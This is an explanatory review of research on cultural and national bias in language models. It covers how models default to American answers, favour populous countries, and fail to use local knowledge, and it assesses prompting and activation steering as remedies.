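*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) criticises the CAMeL-2 study for giving examples of cultural bias without a concrete definition. In practice, the two lists of items serve as the definition, and they are crude. CAMeL counts mosques as Arab and churches as Western, although many Arabs are Christian. Camellia's "Western" category includes Greek, Norwegian and Mexican items but not Australian ones.

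Norms vary widely within the Arab world. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) collected norms for all 22 members of the Arab League. Those for alcohol range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal customs in Lebanon. Suggesting beer for a night out in Beirut would therefore not be odd, though suggesting it after prayer would be odd anywhere.

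India varies at least as much. *Common to Whom?* (2026) reports that people from five Indian regions all agreed on only 39.4% of questions about everyday customs. A model could therefore choose an Indian dish every time, score a perfect 0% on Camellia, and still suggest Punjabi food to people in Kerala.

Models can also treat Arabic-speaking countries as if they shared one culture. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared answers about 14 of these countries. When the questions were asked in Arabic, 66.5% got the same answer for every country, compared with 46.5% in English. The bias score would not detect this, because all the answers could be Arab.

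The two-way split also makes these tests a poor guide to whether models favour global things. Camellia instructed annotators to discard brands and drinks such as Coca-Cola because they belong to no particular culture, which removed some of the most global items. The remaining items are sorted by origin, so pizza and an obscure regional French stew would both count as Western. The score also can't distinguish a US default from a general Western lean, because it treats American and European items alike.

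### From probabilities to answers

Users see the text a model writes, not its probabilities, and the invented lasagna example shows that the two can differ greatly. The opposite mismatch is also possible. A model could get a high bias score by ranking hundreds of obscure Western dishes above obscure Arab ones, yet nearly always write "makloube".

Other research on bias has found the same problem. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) warns that scores based on probabilities may not represent how a model behaves in use. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of models that use the wrong pronouns for people, shows mathematically why the two kinds of test can disagree. Chance plays a part in which word a model writes, so the tests disagree more often when no single word is much more likely than the rest.

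*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026) took a more direct approach by asking native Arabic speakers to rate models' replies to 1,623 Arabic prompts from 1 to 5. The prompts concern values such as family duties and modesty, so the results are weak evidence about names or food, but they cover recent models. Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84, almost the same as the 3.83 for Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 3.55.

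Raters blamed a secular or Western framing in 28% of the low scores they gave Gemini and 33% of those they gave GPT-5. Most of the prompts came from conversations in which users had complained about a culturally unsuitable reply, so ordinary questions would probably cause fewer such problems.

One sentence telling the model to answer from Arabic cultural norms raised Gemini's score to 4.57, above every Arabic-specialised model. In CAMeL, a hint of an Arab context in the sentence had almost no effect on much older models. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first is about values in full answers and the second is about the probabilities of single words. But when the prompt asks for it, recent models can evidently answer in a way that suits Arab users better than their default answers do.

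## Which country does a model assume when the question names none?

When asked about everyday facts in languages other than English, 32 models gave the American answer about half the time, roughly twice as often as coincidence would explain. They gave it alongside a correct local answer far more often than in place of one. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) measured this with LocQA, a set of questions such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

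### How LocQA works

A question that names a country, such as "What is the emergency number in Japan?", tests whether a model can recall a fact. When the same question is asked in Japanese without "in Japan", the answer shows which country the model assumes. A model may correctly give 119 as the number for an ambulance in Japan when the question names the country, and still answer 911 when it doesn't.

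LocQA has 44 questions in 12 languages. Annotators translated each question and answered it for countries where at least a million people speak the language natively. Spanish has twenty countries, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. This gives 49 locales (a few countries appear under two languages) and 44 × 49 = 2,156 answers. Nigeria and India are not among the seven countries for English, so LocQA can't show how a model answers the person in Lagos.

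The translators had to keep the questions ambiguous. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament because "Knesset" would have revealed the country. The models answered each question once in each language, in free form and with no instructions. A Gemini model then identified which of the listed answers each response gave as correct, and people agreed with it in 92% of 80 checks.

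### How the US-default score works

Mor-Lan and colleagues call the US default "Global Bias". Counting American answers would overstate it, because some of them are also right elsewhere. Their score therefore subtracts the overlap:

US default = observed frequency of the American answer − expected frequency

The expected frequency for a question is the share of the language's countries where the American answer is correct. The drinking age is 21 in the United States and in both countries that LocQA pairs with Indonesian, Indonesia and Malaysia. The expected frequency is 1, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the score. In Japan the drinking age is 20, so the expected frequency is 0, and answering "21" in Japanese adds 1 − 0 = 1.

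The researchers averaged these results over all the questions in each language, then over the eleven languages other than English. The American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%, which gives a US default of 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

A model can also get a low score by not giving a usable answer. If it replies to the Indonesian question by asking where the user lives, that response adds 0 − 1 = −1 to its score. The judge found neither a local nor an American answer in 18.2% of all responses and in about half of one model's responses. Models that more often gave usable answers tended to have a higher US default (r = 0.80). Excluding the responses with neither answer produced a similar but not identical ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.81).

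### Replacing the local answer or adding an American one

The score counts a response as American if it offers the American answer at all, even in a list that includes the right local one. Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted these responses into five kinds:

| Kind | What the model does | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gives the right local answer and adds the American one | 17.5% |
| Valid overlap | Gives a local answer that happens to match the American one | About 16% (the remainder of the 50%) |
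| Selection | Prefers the local option that is also valid in the United States | 8.7% |
| Erasure | Gives the American answer instead of a local one | 6.5% |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by contrast with the United States | 1.4% |

Erasure is the clearest failure. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the American constitution, 17 September 1787. Selection is harder to judge. In the paper's example, a model asked in Spanish for the emergency number answered "911", which is wrong in Spain but right in Mexico.

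Many of the intrusions may not be failures. In the paper's example, a model asked in Korean for "my international phone code" replied that it depends on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. The user could be a Korean speaker in Los Angeles, so this is arguably the best reply short of asking where the user is. If added answers did not count, the observed frequency would drop from 50% to 32.5% and the US default from 0.24 to about 0.07.

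The expected frequency also assumes that a model picks one country at random and gives only that country's answer. Suppose an American answer is valid in five of the twenty countries for Spanish, including the United States. A model that lists the answers for all twenty is as fair as possible, but it adds 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 to the US default.

### What models do when they must choose one country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, kept the two behaviours apart. They gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short topics, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. An annotator recorded whether each response followed one country's rules, compared several countries or stayed general. In one version of the test, an added instruction told the model to give only its single best answer. These are the results for all seven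 models together:

| Response | English, no instruction | English, one answer only | Chinese, no instruction | Chinese, one answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6% | 74.5% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| China | 3.6% | 0.7% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Another single country or region | 1.2% | 15.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Several countries | 46.2% | 0.5% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| General | 25.5% | 8.3% | 35.5% | 42.9% |

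In English, the models mostly avoided choosing a country until the instruction forced them to, and then they usually chose the United States. The Chinese models chose it more often than the American ones (81.1% versus 69.6%). In Chinese, hardly any response assumed the United States, even when the instruction forced a choice. This suggests that many of the American answers in LocQA's other languages are additions that would disappear if the model could give only one answer. But much Chinese text is about China, and models might behave differently in Hindi or Indonesian. The topics were also bare phrases about law and government rather than full questions, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

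The US default is therefore probably strongest in English, but LocQA's US-default score leaves English out. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected English questions that people had asked chatbots and gave them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a light version of Gemini 3.1. About 9% of responses used American laws, institutions or norms even though the question gave no hint of a country. Many of the questions, such as one about foods high in protein, hardly depend on the country, so the rate must be higher among those that do.

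Web search did not solve the problem. The rate was 9.1% without search and 13.1% with it, and only Gemini improved significantly. An English search for "unemployment insurance" presumably finds many American pages.

Other studies describe the assumed user more broadly than by country. *LUCid* (2026) reports that most responses to location-sensitive questions assumed a Western setting when the model had no information about the user. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's default answers were better suited to people from Western cultures and people with high incomes, though another language model rated the answers.

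### Regional bias

Models also favour some countries over others that share the same language. LocQA measures this regional bias with a score for each country:

Regional score = the country's share of the model's answers / its share of the answers in the data

A score above 1 means the model favours the country, and a score below 1 means the model neglects it. An answer that is right in several countries counts for all of them.

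In an invented example, a model answers ten questions in Portuguese, for which LocQA includes Brazil and Portugal. On four questions the two countries have the same answer, and the model gives it. On the other six, it gives Brazil's answer five times and Portugal's once. Brazil then has 4 + 5 = 9 matches and Portugal has 4 + 1 = 5. Brazil's share is 9/14, or 64%, and its expected share is 50%, so its score is (9/14) / 0.5 = 1.29. Portugal's score is 0.71. The model's regional bias is the average distance of these scores from 1, which is 0.29.

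| Language | Favoured countries | Neglected countries |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | United States, Spain, Mexico, Argentina | Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua, El Salvador |
| English | United States | South Africa, New Zealand, Australia |
| French | France | Haiti, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali |

Countries with more speakers of the language tended to score higher. The logarithm of the number of speakers explained 41% of the variation in scores, compared with 14% for the number itself. A country with ten times as many speakers scores 0.19 higher on the fitted line. Mor-Lan and colleagues describe models as "demographic probability engines", but this measure leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, has tens of millions of French speakers, but models still neglect it. Population may also be a proxy for the amount of text about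 a country, in which case its effect would be another effect of familiarity.

Whether the models favour large countries too much depends on the baseline. LocQA's baseline treats countries equally, so a preference for Mexico over Honduras counts as a bias. But Mexico has more than ten times as many people, and a question in Spanish is much more likely to come from there. A model that matched its answers to its likely users would favour Mexico by more than ten to one. By that standard, the models favour Honduras, because the fitted line puts Mexico only about 0.2 above it. The gap is small partly because answers that both countries share pull their scores together.

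### Differences between topics

The US default and regional bias were strongest in different topics:

| Topic | American answer observed | American answer expected | US default | Regional bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 40.6% | 10.3% | 0.304 | 0.228 |
| Language | 68.8% | 45.5% | 0.233 | 0.048 |
| Holidays and calendar | 66.6% | 47.2% | 0.195 | 0.155 |
| Leisure and culture | 38.2% | 31.1% | 0.071 | 0.687 |
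| Law | 58.9% | 53.8% | 0.052 | 0.179 |

Leisure and culture shows little US default and by far the strongest regional bias. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that on cultural topics models avoid the US default but favour the most populous countries. Their evidence is thin, because the topic has only three questions, on whether the national football team has won the World Cup, how many children the average family has, and what the retirement age is. A single answer can therefore change a country's score enormously. A plain "yes" to the first question also favours past winners such as Uruguay, which has fewer than four million people.

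The US default was even lower for law, also based on three questions. Overlap made the highest possible score lower there (0.462), because the American answer was right in more than half of cases. But the models scored 0.052, only 11% of that maximum, compared with 34% for questions about the state and country, so overlap doesn't explain the whole difference.

In the language topic, the "American" answer is the one for English. If a model is asked in Korean about the usual word order in a sentence and describes English, it has a bias towards English, which may have little to do with the United States.

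### Does instruction tuning cause the US default?

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, using families such as Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers released both versions. An untuned model may not answer a bare question, so the researchers first gave both versions three solved examples whose answers don't vary by country, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

The US default rose with tuning in every model family, while regional bias usually fell. Larger models had a stronger US default both before and after tuning. Tuned models also gave more answers to each question, and the US default rose most where the number of answers rose most (r = 0.95). The link between more answers and lower regional bias was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.47, p = 0.146).

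The researchers call the models' increased tendency to default to the United States a "cultural alignment tax". They argue that tuning rewards models for being helpful, so the models give a wider range of answers and tend to use the United States as the extra example.

The first half of this account is plausible, but the scores would show the same pattern even if tuning had only made the models write longer lists. For example, if tuning made the model that answered ten questions in Portuguese always list the answers for Brazil, Portugal and the United States, its regional bias would fall from 0.29 to 0 and its US default would rise to the maximum. It could still treat Brazil as the user's most likely country.

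The correlation of 0.95 also partly results from the method. For Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese, the judge looked for only the American answer and one other country's. If the number of answers includes the American one, as the paper's definition suggests, any second answer in those languages had to be American.

LocQA also does not show that models single out the United States when they add a foreign example, because the judge's list did not include answers from other foreign countries. The model that answered the Korean question about phone codes also gave Japan's, but this did not affect its score. Mor-Lan and colleagues do not report how often models add British, Japanese or Chinese answers, which would show whether models add American answers more often than other foreign ones. They also do not compare erasures alone before and after tuning, which would show whether tuning makes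 models more likely to mistake the user for an American.

Two studies avoid the problem of lists by making models choose among fixed options. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) gave older models 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Tuning raised the models' agreement with Americans relative to their agreement with people in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to their agreement with people in Brazil, Germany and Australia. The shift was therefore towards several countries, not just the United States.

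Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven pairs of untuned and tuned models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. Most untuned models were close to neutral. After tuning, the three Western families had shifted against China and three of the four Chinese families had shifted towards it, so six of the seven moved in the direction one would expect from where the developer is based. That count could easily be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also used the size of the shifts was significant (p = 0.032). Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from about even to odds of roughly 18 to 1 in China's favour, and it was the only model to end up clearly pro-China.

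Qwen models are also among those that assumed the United States more often after tuning in LocQA. Tuning can apparently make a model favor China's position in a dispute and mention the United States more often in a list of facts, so a bias toward one country can't explain both results.

Another possible cause is the data that developers use for tuning. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, had a language model label 5.6 million pieces of text. They found cultural content in 65% of a large web collection used for the first stage of training, but only 12% of a set of instructions and 18% of a set of rated answers. Much of the instruction data is mathematics. The drop is probably exaggerated, because the researchers labelled whole web documents but only the prompts in the tuning data, and a long document has more chances to mention something cultural. A shortage of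 cultural examples also wouldn't explain why models default to the United States in particular.

American spelling and vocabulary in tuning data could be a sign that the examples are American, though a text with American spelling can still give the emergency number for Kenya. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched 21 public tuning datasets for words that differ between American and British English. The American form was more common in every dataset, with a share of 76% overall and 81% in data on preferences and safety. But in the six collections they checked from the first stage of training, the American share was already 73% to 87% for spelling and 61% to 75% for vocabulary. Tuning data is thus at most slightly more American in its wording than the data used before it.

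Tuning clearly makes models mention the United States more often. The evidence that it makes them assume an American user is much weaker.

### When the question states the country

Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated the questions with the country named first, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models that got more than 70% of these right, the more accurate models tended to have a larger share of American answers among their errors (r = 0.64). The researchers take this as a sign that the US default persists as models improve and that making models larger will not remove it.

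However, the American share of errors can grow even as the number of American errors falls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and gives the American answer in 3 of its 30 errors, while a better model gets 90 right and gives the American answer in 2 of its 10 errors. The share doubles from 10% to 20%, but the number falls from 3 to 2. The judge's instructions for this test were also looser than before, because the American answer counted even if the model mentioned it only for comparison. Some of these errors may therefore be wrong Mexican answers that also mention the American one.

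## Do models lack local knowledge or fail to use it?

When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers "orange". When asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan, it answers "green", which is right for most pumpkins there. The model has learned the local fact but doesn't use it when the language of the question is the only hint. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this kind of difference the explicit–implicit gap. An explicit prompt states the country, while an implicit prompt hints at it only through its language.

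When a model has local knowledge but doesn't use it, a person in Lagos can get a better answer just by adding "I live in Nigeria" to the prompt.

### How the researchers measured the gap

Veselovsky and colleagues prepared four versions of each question:

| | Country not stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | Which of these names is most likely to be mine? | I live in Turkey. Which of these names is most likely to be mine? |
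| Local language | The same question in Turkish | The same two sentences in Turkish |

The other local languages were Russian, French and Bengali. The questions covered names, cities and customs, and each had two options, typically one American and one local, so guessing would give the local answer half the time. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders. Their formula for the gap compares opposite corners of the table:

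Gap = P(local answer | English, country stated) − P(local answer | local language, country not stated)

Most gaps across the seven models were above 10 percentage points. The largest was 68 points, for Bengali in Aya 8B, a model built for many languages. Larger models had smaller gaps. The average fell from 37 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in Llama 3.1 70B, and from 35 in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in Gemma 2 27B.

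A much weaker cue than a stated country was often enough to narrow the gap. Putting a single word such as "baklava", "lira" or "Istanbul" before the question greatly reduced it in all models and languages. Similarly, models recommended brands such as Craftsman only after strong hints.

### What the gap mixes together

The formula compares prompts that differ in both language and context. In an invented example, a model gives the local answer 90% of the time in English with the country stated, 80% in Turkish with the country stated, and 60% in Turkish without it. The gap is 90 − 60 = 30 points, of which 20 come from the missing country (80 − 60) and 10 from the model's weaker Turkish (90 − 80). A model with poor Bengali can therefore have a large gap even if it always recognises Bengali as a cue, which may partly explain Aya's 68 points.

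Weak language skills can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared for American questions in English. Models chose the American answer more often when told that the user lived in the United States, even though the language stayed the same. This is odd if models already assume an American user. The researchers suggest that English is too widely used to indicate a single country.

The type of question matters as well. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

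| Questions | Local answer, country not stated | Local answer, country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 100% |
| Names | 60.7% | 90.9% |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 55.7% | 78.6% |
| CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about customs | 75.2% | 86.0% |

The cities questions ask where the user most likely lives, with options such as Chicago and Istanbul. A model that has just read "I live in Turkey" needs only basic geography to choose Istanbul. Without that sentence, it has to guess something personal about the user, and GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the cities questions. The questions about customs are a better test of whether a model has unused local knowledge, and the gap on those was 11 to 23 points, compared with 57 on the cities questions.

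When the prompt stated the country, 14% of the CulturalBench answers were still wrong, and some models in LocQA gave American answers even when the prompt named another locale. So models fail to use some of the local knowledge they have, but they also seem to lack some of what they need.

### Separating language skill from local knowledge

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to remove the effect of weak language skills. They gave about 80 models two kinds of multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. General questions, such as those about science, have the same answer everywhere. Local questions came mostly from regional exams and benchmarks and covered topics such as a country's history, laws or food. Every local question began by naming the country, whichever language it was in, so the study separates the effect of language from the effect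 of not naming the country.

The researchers first calculated two gaps for each model and language:

GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions

LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on local questions

"Global" here means only that the answer doesn't depend on the place. GlobalGap measures how much worse the model handles the language. LocalGap includes the same handicap plus any advantage from asking about a culture in its own language. Subtracting one from the other should leave that advantage:

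KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

Plain accuracy would not work well here because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty, and a drop from 95% to 90% isn't equivalent to one from 55% to 50%. The researchers therefore used the Rasch model, a standard tool for scoring exams:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is a model's ability in one language on one kind of question, and b is the question's difficulty. If θ equals b, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if θ is 1 higher than b, the chance is 73%. The researchers assumed that translating a question doesn't change its difficulty, so b cancels out when they compare the same question in two languages.

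GlobalGap was never above zero and averaged −0.79. A model that answers 70% of general questions correctly in English would get only about 51% right in the other language. LocalGap was mixed, but KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. The table groups the languages by how much digital text and other data they have:

| Languages, from least to most data | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
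|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

For instance, models answered questions about Nepal slightly better in English than in Nepali. But the gap was far smaller than on general questions, which suggests that asking in Nepali helped them recall facts about Nepal. Zhang and colleagues call this a masked advantage because the models' poor Nepali hides it. In the strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was mostly visible without correcting for language ability.

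The KnowledgeGap also varied with a model's country of origin. On Chinese questions, it was 1.44 for Chinese models and 0.74 for the others. Models from the United Arab Emirates had a similar lead in Arabic (1.25 against 0.65), and French models had a smaller one in French (1.05 against 0.75), although there were only two Emirati and three French models. In ChoiceEval, by contrast, a Chinese model did not particularly favor Chinese brands. Training on more Chinese text may teach a model facts about China without changing what it recommends to someone who asks in English.

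The direction of translation is a serious problem for the KnowledgeGap because the general questions were originally in English and the local ones in the local language. If translation makes questions even slightly harder, models will do better in English on the general questions and in the local language on the local ones. A loss of 0.3 each way would produce a KnowledgeGap of 0.6 with no cultural effect, and the averages in the table are only 0.68 to 0.95. Native speakers removed poor translations, but a good translation can still replace a familiar local term with an unfamiliar English one. Models may also have seen the original exam questions in training, which would have the same effect.

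The KnowledgeGap also doesn't measure how much a model has learned. A model that gets only 45% of Nepali questions right in both languages would still have a large KnowledgeGap if its general Nepali were poor enough. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weaker answers in a local language are often due to language skill rather than missing knowledge. Their evidence supports the role of language skill better than it rules out missing knowledge.

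### The user's language against a stated country

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, compared the two cues directly in an audit of personal advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users in ten countries. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting individual choice first). These are the average scores:

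| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| English, country not stated | 4.23 |
| Local language, country not stated | 3.94 |
| Local language, country stated | 3.74 |
| English, country stated | 3.71 |

Stating the country in an English prompt changed the advice more than switching to the local language did. Once the prompt stated the country, the language made almost no difference on average. In the local language, Claude's advice became slightly more family-centred and Gemini's slightly more individualist, each by 0.14 points. Neither shift would be statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests (p = 0.017 and 0.034, in three comparisons), though the audit presents them as opposite ways of adapting.

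When a Nigerian writes in English, the language doesn't indicate their country. The score for Nigeria was 4.17 when the prompt didn't name the country and 3.78 when it did, while Jeripity Venkata estimated local values at 1.94 from the World Values Survey, a large international poll. This comparison is crude because it uses attitudes to divorce to judge advice about arranged marriage. A gap between a model's advice and local opinion also isn't evidence that the model lacks local knowledge. A model may have learned that many families disapprove of therapy and still advise a severely anxious user to see a therapist.

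For Japan, stating the country moved the advice further from the survey estimate of 4.07. The average score fell from 3.90 in Japanese without the country to 3.50 in English with it. The models seem to have used an outdated picture of Japan as a society where the group comes first, so naming a country can bring out stereotypes as well as facts.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found that the way a prompt brings in the country matters too. They asked four models 101 questions from the same survey and measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each answer and those of real people in the country. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models than the same question in plain English:

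| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Model plays a person from there | Model predicts a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Using the local language alone usually moved the answers slightly away from local opinion. Telling GPT-5.4 the user's country changed its answers by 0.166 on average but brought them only 0.007 closer to local opinion. The improvement was ten times larger when it was asked to predict what a local person would say. GPT-5.4 had evidently learned more about local opinion than it used when it was told the user's country. That doesn't mean it should use that knowledge, since a user who asks for the model's view hasn't asked for the average view in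 their country.

Even GPT-5.4's predictions had a distance of 0.270. Some of this distance is unavoidable because the model gives one answer while people in a country disagree. If 62% say yes and 38% say no, the best single answer is still 0.38 away.

Studies of other models also found that naming a country has a limited effect. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), naming a country moved seven of eight models closer to the expected culture, but the models had trouble with Japan and China. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had ten older models play an average person from each of 20 countries, and the answers for all the countries clustered around the middle. The models may have learned little about how the countries differ, though they may also have been avoiding extreme options.

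### The cost of stating the country

A sentence such as "I live in Turkey" is the cheapest remedy, but it makes creative writing more uniform. Veselovsky and colleagues gave models 24 open-ended prompts, such as one for a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 answers to each. They then measured how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum:

| Model | Country not stated | Country stated |
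|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

The increase is small, and for GPT-4o it is within the margin of error. Some increase is also inevitable, because thirty stories set in Turkey have more in common than thirty stories that could be set anywhere.

The effect on stereotypes was larger. GPT-4o compared pairs of Gemma 2 9B's answers and judged which relied more on clichés about the culture. For Turkish, it judged the answer with the country stated more clichéd in 22.2% of comparisons and the answer without it more clichéd in 0.3%. The highest figure was for English answers about the United States, at 40.3% against 0.8%. But GPT-4o also judged answers with the country stated more faithful to the culture more often, in 26.7% of comparisons against 8.3% for Turkish.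 Answers without a stated country may have contained too little local detail to be either accurate or clichéd.

### How steering works

Steering changes a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. Veselovsky and colleagues adjusted these numbers as follows:

1. Give the model many questions that state the country, and record the numbers at one layer.
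2. Do the same with the country removed from the questions.
3. Average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector, which captures what mentioning the country changes.
4. While the model answers a new question without a stated country, add the vector to its numbers at that layer.

In symbols, with h for the numbers and α for the strength of the change:

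v = average(h with country) − average(h without country)

h′ = h + αv

Suppose the list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) with the country and (1, 2) without it. The vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding it at a strength of 2 would change the model's numbers for a new question from (0, 4) to (4, 2).

To find a suitable layer, the researchers copied activations from a run where the prompt named the country into a run where it didn't, one layer at a time, and checked when the answer became local. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the answer changed between about layers 23 and 30. *YaPO* (2026) repeated the test with questions about Egypt and Morocco and found that layer 28 of the same model worked best.

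### What steering achieves

Across the five countries, steering raised Gemma 2 9B's average share of local answers from 58.6% to 72.7%. Stating the country raised it to 88.9%, so steering closed a little under half of the gap. Most of the gain came from easy questions, such as those about cities, where the share rose from 42.6% to 79.7%. On CulturalBench, where steering would matter more, the share rose only from 75.2% to 76.9%.

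With only two options, a vector could succeed by steering the model away from anything American. Another test therefore used five options, each from a different country. A model that only avoided the American option and guessed among the other four would be right 25% of the time. Steering raised the share of correct answers from 28.5% to 52.6% for Turkey, so the vector carried information more specific than "not American". For France, steering raised the share only from 23.3% to 30.8%.

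The written answers were less precise. When the researchers asked for a traditional dance, the vector for Bangladesh produced Bharatanatyam, from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. When they asked for a local dish, the vector for Turkey produced a Syrian dip and the one for Russia produced Ukrainian borscht. These are single examples, but they suggest a vector can lead the model to the right region but the wrong country.

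Steering kept the answers varied. Similarity among the Turkish answers was 0.411 with steering, compared with 0.434 when the prompt stated the country and 0.396 with neither. GPT-4o rated steered answers as less stereotyped than those given when the country was stated in four of the five languages, all but French, though the difference for Bengali was negligible.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a more selective method in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded to olives and olive oil and was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. They combined the features that best distinguished 22 countries and used them to steer three models.

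Two other models judged the answers. For Gemma 2 9B, steered answers were more faithful than answers to prompts that said "I am from [country]" in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. Their cultural details were rarer in 53% of comparisons and less rare in 17%. Combining the two remedies worked better still. Khanuja and colleagues take this as evidence that models have learned uncommon local facts that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

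That is plausible for Thailand, where steering won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost three. For Egypt it won five and lost eleven, and it helped only when the prompt also named the country. The overall win rate is probably too high, because the researchers set the steering strength for each country by looking for the smallest value that beat the explicit prompt. They also included only countries with at least 500 statements in a database of cultural facts. This left out Nigeria and every other country in sub-Saharan Africa, and steering can bring out little about a country if the model has learned little about it.

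Other attempts at steering have gained less. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), an entry in a competition on cultural questions, reports average gains of under half a percentage point across the settings tested. Steering had no effect at most layers and made the answers worse at some, and the best layer depended on the language and the type of question. Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, so ChatGPT users can't do it themselves, but they can say where they live in their prompts.

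### Sharing knowledge across languages can erase local answers

Developers want a fact that a model learned in English to be available in Korean too. Cross-lingual alignment is one way to do this. It makes the model's internal activity more similar for sentences that mean the same thing in different languages. This helps with facts that are the same everywhere, such as the share of water in the human body, but it may also carry American customs into Korean answers.

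In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) measured both effects in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked multiple-choice questions in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic, and removed the country from the local questions so that the language was the only cue.

| Version of the model | General questions correct | Local questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% | 47.6% |
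| Trained on translated instructions | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| Also trained to prefer replies in the question's language | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| Also trained to give translations similar internal activity | 61.2% | 45.0% |

Every method improved general knowledge and worsened local answers. The largest drop was in Arabic, where accuracy on local questions fell from 38.9% to 31.7% under the method that rewards replies in the question's language. Alignment may not be the only cause, because the two methods that worsened local answers most also used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, ten times higher than the first method's.

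Han and colleagues then steered the models with vectors derived from questions that did and did not name a country. Steering worked best at layer 28 of 48, where it raised the original model's accuracy on local questions from 47.6% to 55.3%, with no loss on general ones. Steering towards English improved general knowledge most at an earlier layer, layer 20. The gain on local questions shows that much of the local knowledge was present but unused.

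They conclude that alignment suppresses some local knowledge and permanently destroys some, since the aligned models, even when steered, always scored below the steered original. But steering added the same 7.6 points to the original, the version trained on translated instructions, and the version that had lost the most. It seems to have helped every model in the same way instead of undoing the damage from alignment. The remaining 3.4-point gap might be lost knowledge, or knowledge that this steering vector doesn't reach.

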